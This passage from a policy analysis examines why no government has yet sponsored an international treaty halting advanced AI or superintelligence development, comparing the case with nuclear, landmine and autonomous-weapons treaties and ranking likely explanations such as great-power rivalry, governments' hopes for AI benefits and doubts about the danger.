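Many supporters of a halt want the United States and China to lead it. In September, Sanders urged Trump and Xi to use their summit to discuss a treaty that would temporarily halt advanced AI development and prevent superintelligence, Pragya reports in *Bernie Sanders echoes Dario Amodei and Sam Altman on slowing down development*. The two leaders agreed only to a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months, which is small enough for the United States to fear losing it and for China to hope to close it.

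Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, acknowledges that competition to lead in AI is a serious obstacle, but he says rival blocs increasingly share concern about AI. All five permanent members of the Security Council helped to fund his institute's new centre on AI and security, according to Boston 25 News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, though paying for research is much easier than giving up a technology.

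Rivalry is a strong explanation for why no halt is in force, but a weaker one for why no third country has proposed a halt, because smaller states sponsored both weapons treaties against great-power opposition. In 2021 campaigners hoped that willing states could agree on autonomous weapons first and then pressure the others, an approach that Stern says had largely worked for anti-personnel landmines. But Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined.

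A small government might therefore expect little from a treaty on superintelligence that the two leading powers ignored. But it would lose almost nothing by proposing, as Sanders did, that they negotiate, so rivalry does not explain why no government has done even that.

Other states may be unwilling to offend Washington because they rely on American models, and the American government has already shown that it can take these away. According to Miotti's article in Persuasion, it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, and Anthropic had to disable the model. A minister could reasonably worry that a quarrel over a treaty would lead to a similar loss of access. This is an inference about motives. Burnham, for example, presented closeness to the United States as an asset. The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026) reports that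 he told the UN "we are America's closest ally" and offered Britain as an "honest broker".

The nuclear ban offers some support for this explanation. Before the 2016 vote, the United States urged its NATO allies to oppose negotiations. Norway, which had hosted the first conference, then stayed away from the negotiations. The Netherlands took part and cast the only vote against the treaty. Yet Belgium, a NATO member, sponsored the proposal on autonomous weapons, as did Mexico and Panama, which depend heavily on trade with the United States. Fear of Washington may explain Britain's caution, but not why Austria or Brazil hasn't proposed a halt.

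Small states also have practical difficulties with any treaty. *Strained missions*, a study of diplomats from the Global South in the autonomous weapons talks, cites earlier research that lists limited resources, poor access to information and little political weight. These difficulties reduce the number of possible sponsors, but they did not stop Panama.

### What governments would give up

MIRI's draft and Miotti and Wasil's draft both set caps below the compute used to train models already on the market. American and Chinese companies would lose a great deal under either draft, so their governments have an obvious reason to refuse. For most countries the immediate loss would be small, because few have companies that train models above 10^24 FLOP and MIRI's agreement would let people keep using existing models.

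Governments' reluctance to lose the value they already get from AI also can't explain why the other proposals lack sponsors. The conditional AI safety treaty would let safety institutes choose the threshold, and they could set it above every model in use. FLI's statement covers only a system that nobody has built.

Many governments also expect to need better AI than they have now. In her January reply to Hunt, Lloyd described five "AI growth zones" to speed up data centre construction and a unit that is investing more than £500 million in British AI companies. In the same debate, the Labour peer Lord Stevenson asked her to confirm that the government had "no plan to suppress" the development of superintelligence, according to Parallel Parliament. On another occasion, a minister promised to legislate "without stifling innovation and keeping the United Kingdom globally competitive", according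 to Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence*.

Poorer countries have a similar concern. Dwan helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on technology. She told Goldberg that some developing countries suspected that talk of AI safety was a way to deny them the technology. They had seen nuclear non-proliferation in much the same way. She thinks governments have since moved closer together on safety. But at a UN meeting on AI in Geneva, some still argued that policy should address unequal access to computing infrastructure as well as risk, according to Pax Christi's *Governing AI in Geneva*. India did not sign even the Finnish and Norwegian call, according to The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, a column that doesn't give India's reason.

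The states that usually sponsor weapons bans have not sponsored a halt, partly because a compute cap would require them to forgo technology that they hope to use in their own hospitals, schools and companies. Nearly all the states that voted for the nuclear ban had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT, so they were asking others to give something up. The governments behind the autonomous weapons proposal are not among the leading makers of such weapons. For these states, a compute cap would resemble the NPT, which most of them joined but many consider unfair, more than the nuclear ban, which several of them wrote.

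The landmine treaty is a partial exception, because its members have destroyed more than 50 million of their own mines. But mines are cheap, and governments did not expect their countries' prosperity to depend on them.

The explanation fits compute caps better than it fits a ban on superintelligence alone, which advocates say would leave medical and commercial AI untouched. Governments may doubt that a ban would stay that narrow, especially since ControlAI's own British bill would also criminalise automated AI research. No official statement confirms that this is why they have held back.

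### Doubts about the danger

British ministers are unsure how to define superintelligence and whether anyone can build it. But Lloyd said in a written answer in December 2025 that the possibility must be taken seriously, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

States sponsored a treaty on autonomous weapons even though definitions were disputed and limits would be hard to verify. After 12 years of CCW talks, governments still haven't settled which weapons to prohibit and which to regulate, and the chair of the November conference said the next two years would clarify this. The CCW has no inspectors, and an autonomous drone can look identical to one that a soldier flies by remote control. The United States and China have better reason to insist on reliable checks before they join a halt, because each could be giving up its lead or its hope of catching up.

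A more plausible reason the proposals have no sponsor is that governments doubt the danger. Finke argues that states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they strongly believed in the risk. He cites a report that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at one in three or higher. Governments negotiating over autonomous weapons can see armed drones in current wars. For superintelligence they have only forecasts, and experts disagree about those.

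Even leaders who accept the warnings don't always support a ban. The Journal reports that Burnham told the UN the industry's warnings of an existential risk must be heeded, while Trump called concern about AI a "hoax". Burnham nevertheless proposed principles and standards, and his government would not back Sobel's bill. He may think the risk is small, or that standards would reduce it enough.

Standards also give a leader something to offer worried voters, and they require giving up far less than a ban would. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) similarly recommends that countries that can't match the United States and China agree on common safety baselines and link existing rules. This would strengthen their collective position, though the two powers would remain dominant. Such measures are useful whether or not there is a ban, so a leader who chooses them isn't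 necessarily avoiding the question of one.

However, a milder option does not normally prevent a stronger one from finding a sponsor. CCW members had agreed on non-binding principles for autonomous weapons by 2019, but seven governments still asked for a treaty in 2026. The milder wording in Geneva mattered later, when it let governments that opposed binding rules agree to continue the work. In the superintelligence debate, nobody has yet proposed a measure strong enough for diplomats to weaken.

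### Do leaders misunderstand the danger, or reject the remedy?

Miotti thinks leaders have yet to understand the danger, as do Scher and colleagues. Miotti writes in Persuasion that most policymakers have heard only AI executives' stories of high profits. He also sees "minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation".

The sceptics in the House of Lords thought a moratorium would fail even if leaders understood. Neville-Jones and Tarassenko cited Trump and enforcement as obstacles, and Stevenson saw little chance of international agreement on how to regulate AI. Hunt had already argued, before they raised these objections, that states agreed to reduce their nuclear arsenals during the Cold War, when times were at least as turbulent.

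The sceptics are right that understanding isn't enough, as Burnham's response suggests. They also treat poor prospects as a reason not to propose a treaty, but the autonomous weapons treaty had sponsors despite its poor prospects. Miotti is probably right that leaders would act differently if they thought extinction was likely, though this is hard to test.

### Which explanations fit best

The ranking below runs from the best fit to the worst. It is a judgement about governments' motives, which they rarely state in full.

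| Explanation | How well it fits the cases |
|---|---|
| Governments want the AI that a halt would deny them | fits every case, though less closely for a ban on superintelligence alone |
| Governments doubt the danger | fits every case, but private beliefs are hard to observe |
| The United States and China would have to lead | explains why no halt is in force, and only partly why nobody has proposed one |
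| There has been too little time | could explain the lack of a formal proposal, but not the lack of any government calling for a ban |
| Other states depend on the United States | fits Britain and Norway better than Austria, Brazil or Mexico |
| Signing is cheaper than sponsoring | explains the many signatures, but a sponsor can leave the details until later |
| Governments doubt the definition or verification | explains caution in Washington and Beijing, but autonomous weapons raise the same problems |
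| Milder texts are available | they existed for autonomous weapons too |
| Nonprofits wrote the drafts | Costa Rica put forward such a draft in 1997 |

Governments' hopes for AI and their doubts about its dangers are difficult to separate as explanations. A government that expects great benefits from AI has a motive to discount warnings about it, and unless it takes the warnings seriously, it has no reason to give up the benefits. A serious accident could change both views at once. Better evidence of the danger might not persuade governments to sponsor a treaty if they still believed that their own companies could build superintelligence safely.

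If this ranking is right, the first sponsor is more likely to be a country like Austria or Costa Rica than Britain. Both have experience proposing weapons treaties and have no leading AI developer to protect. Such a government would also find a short prohibition on superintelligence easier to sponsor than MIRI's agreement, which would restrict its access to chips and leave the United States and China in charge.
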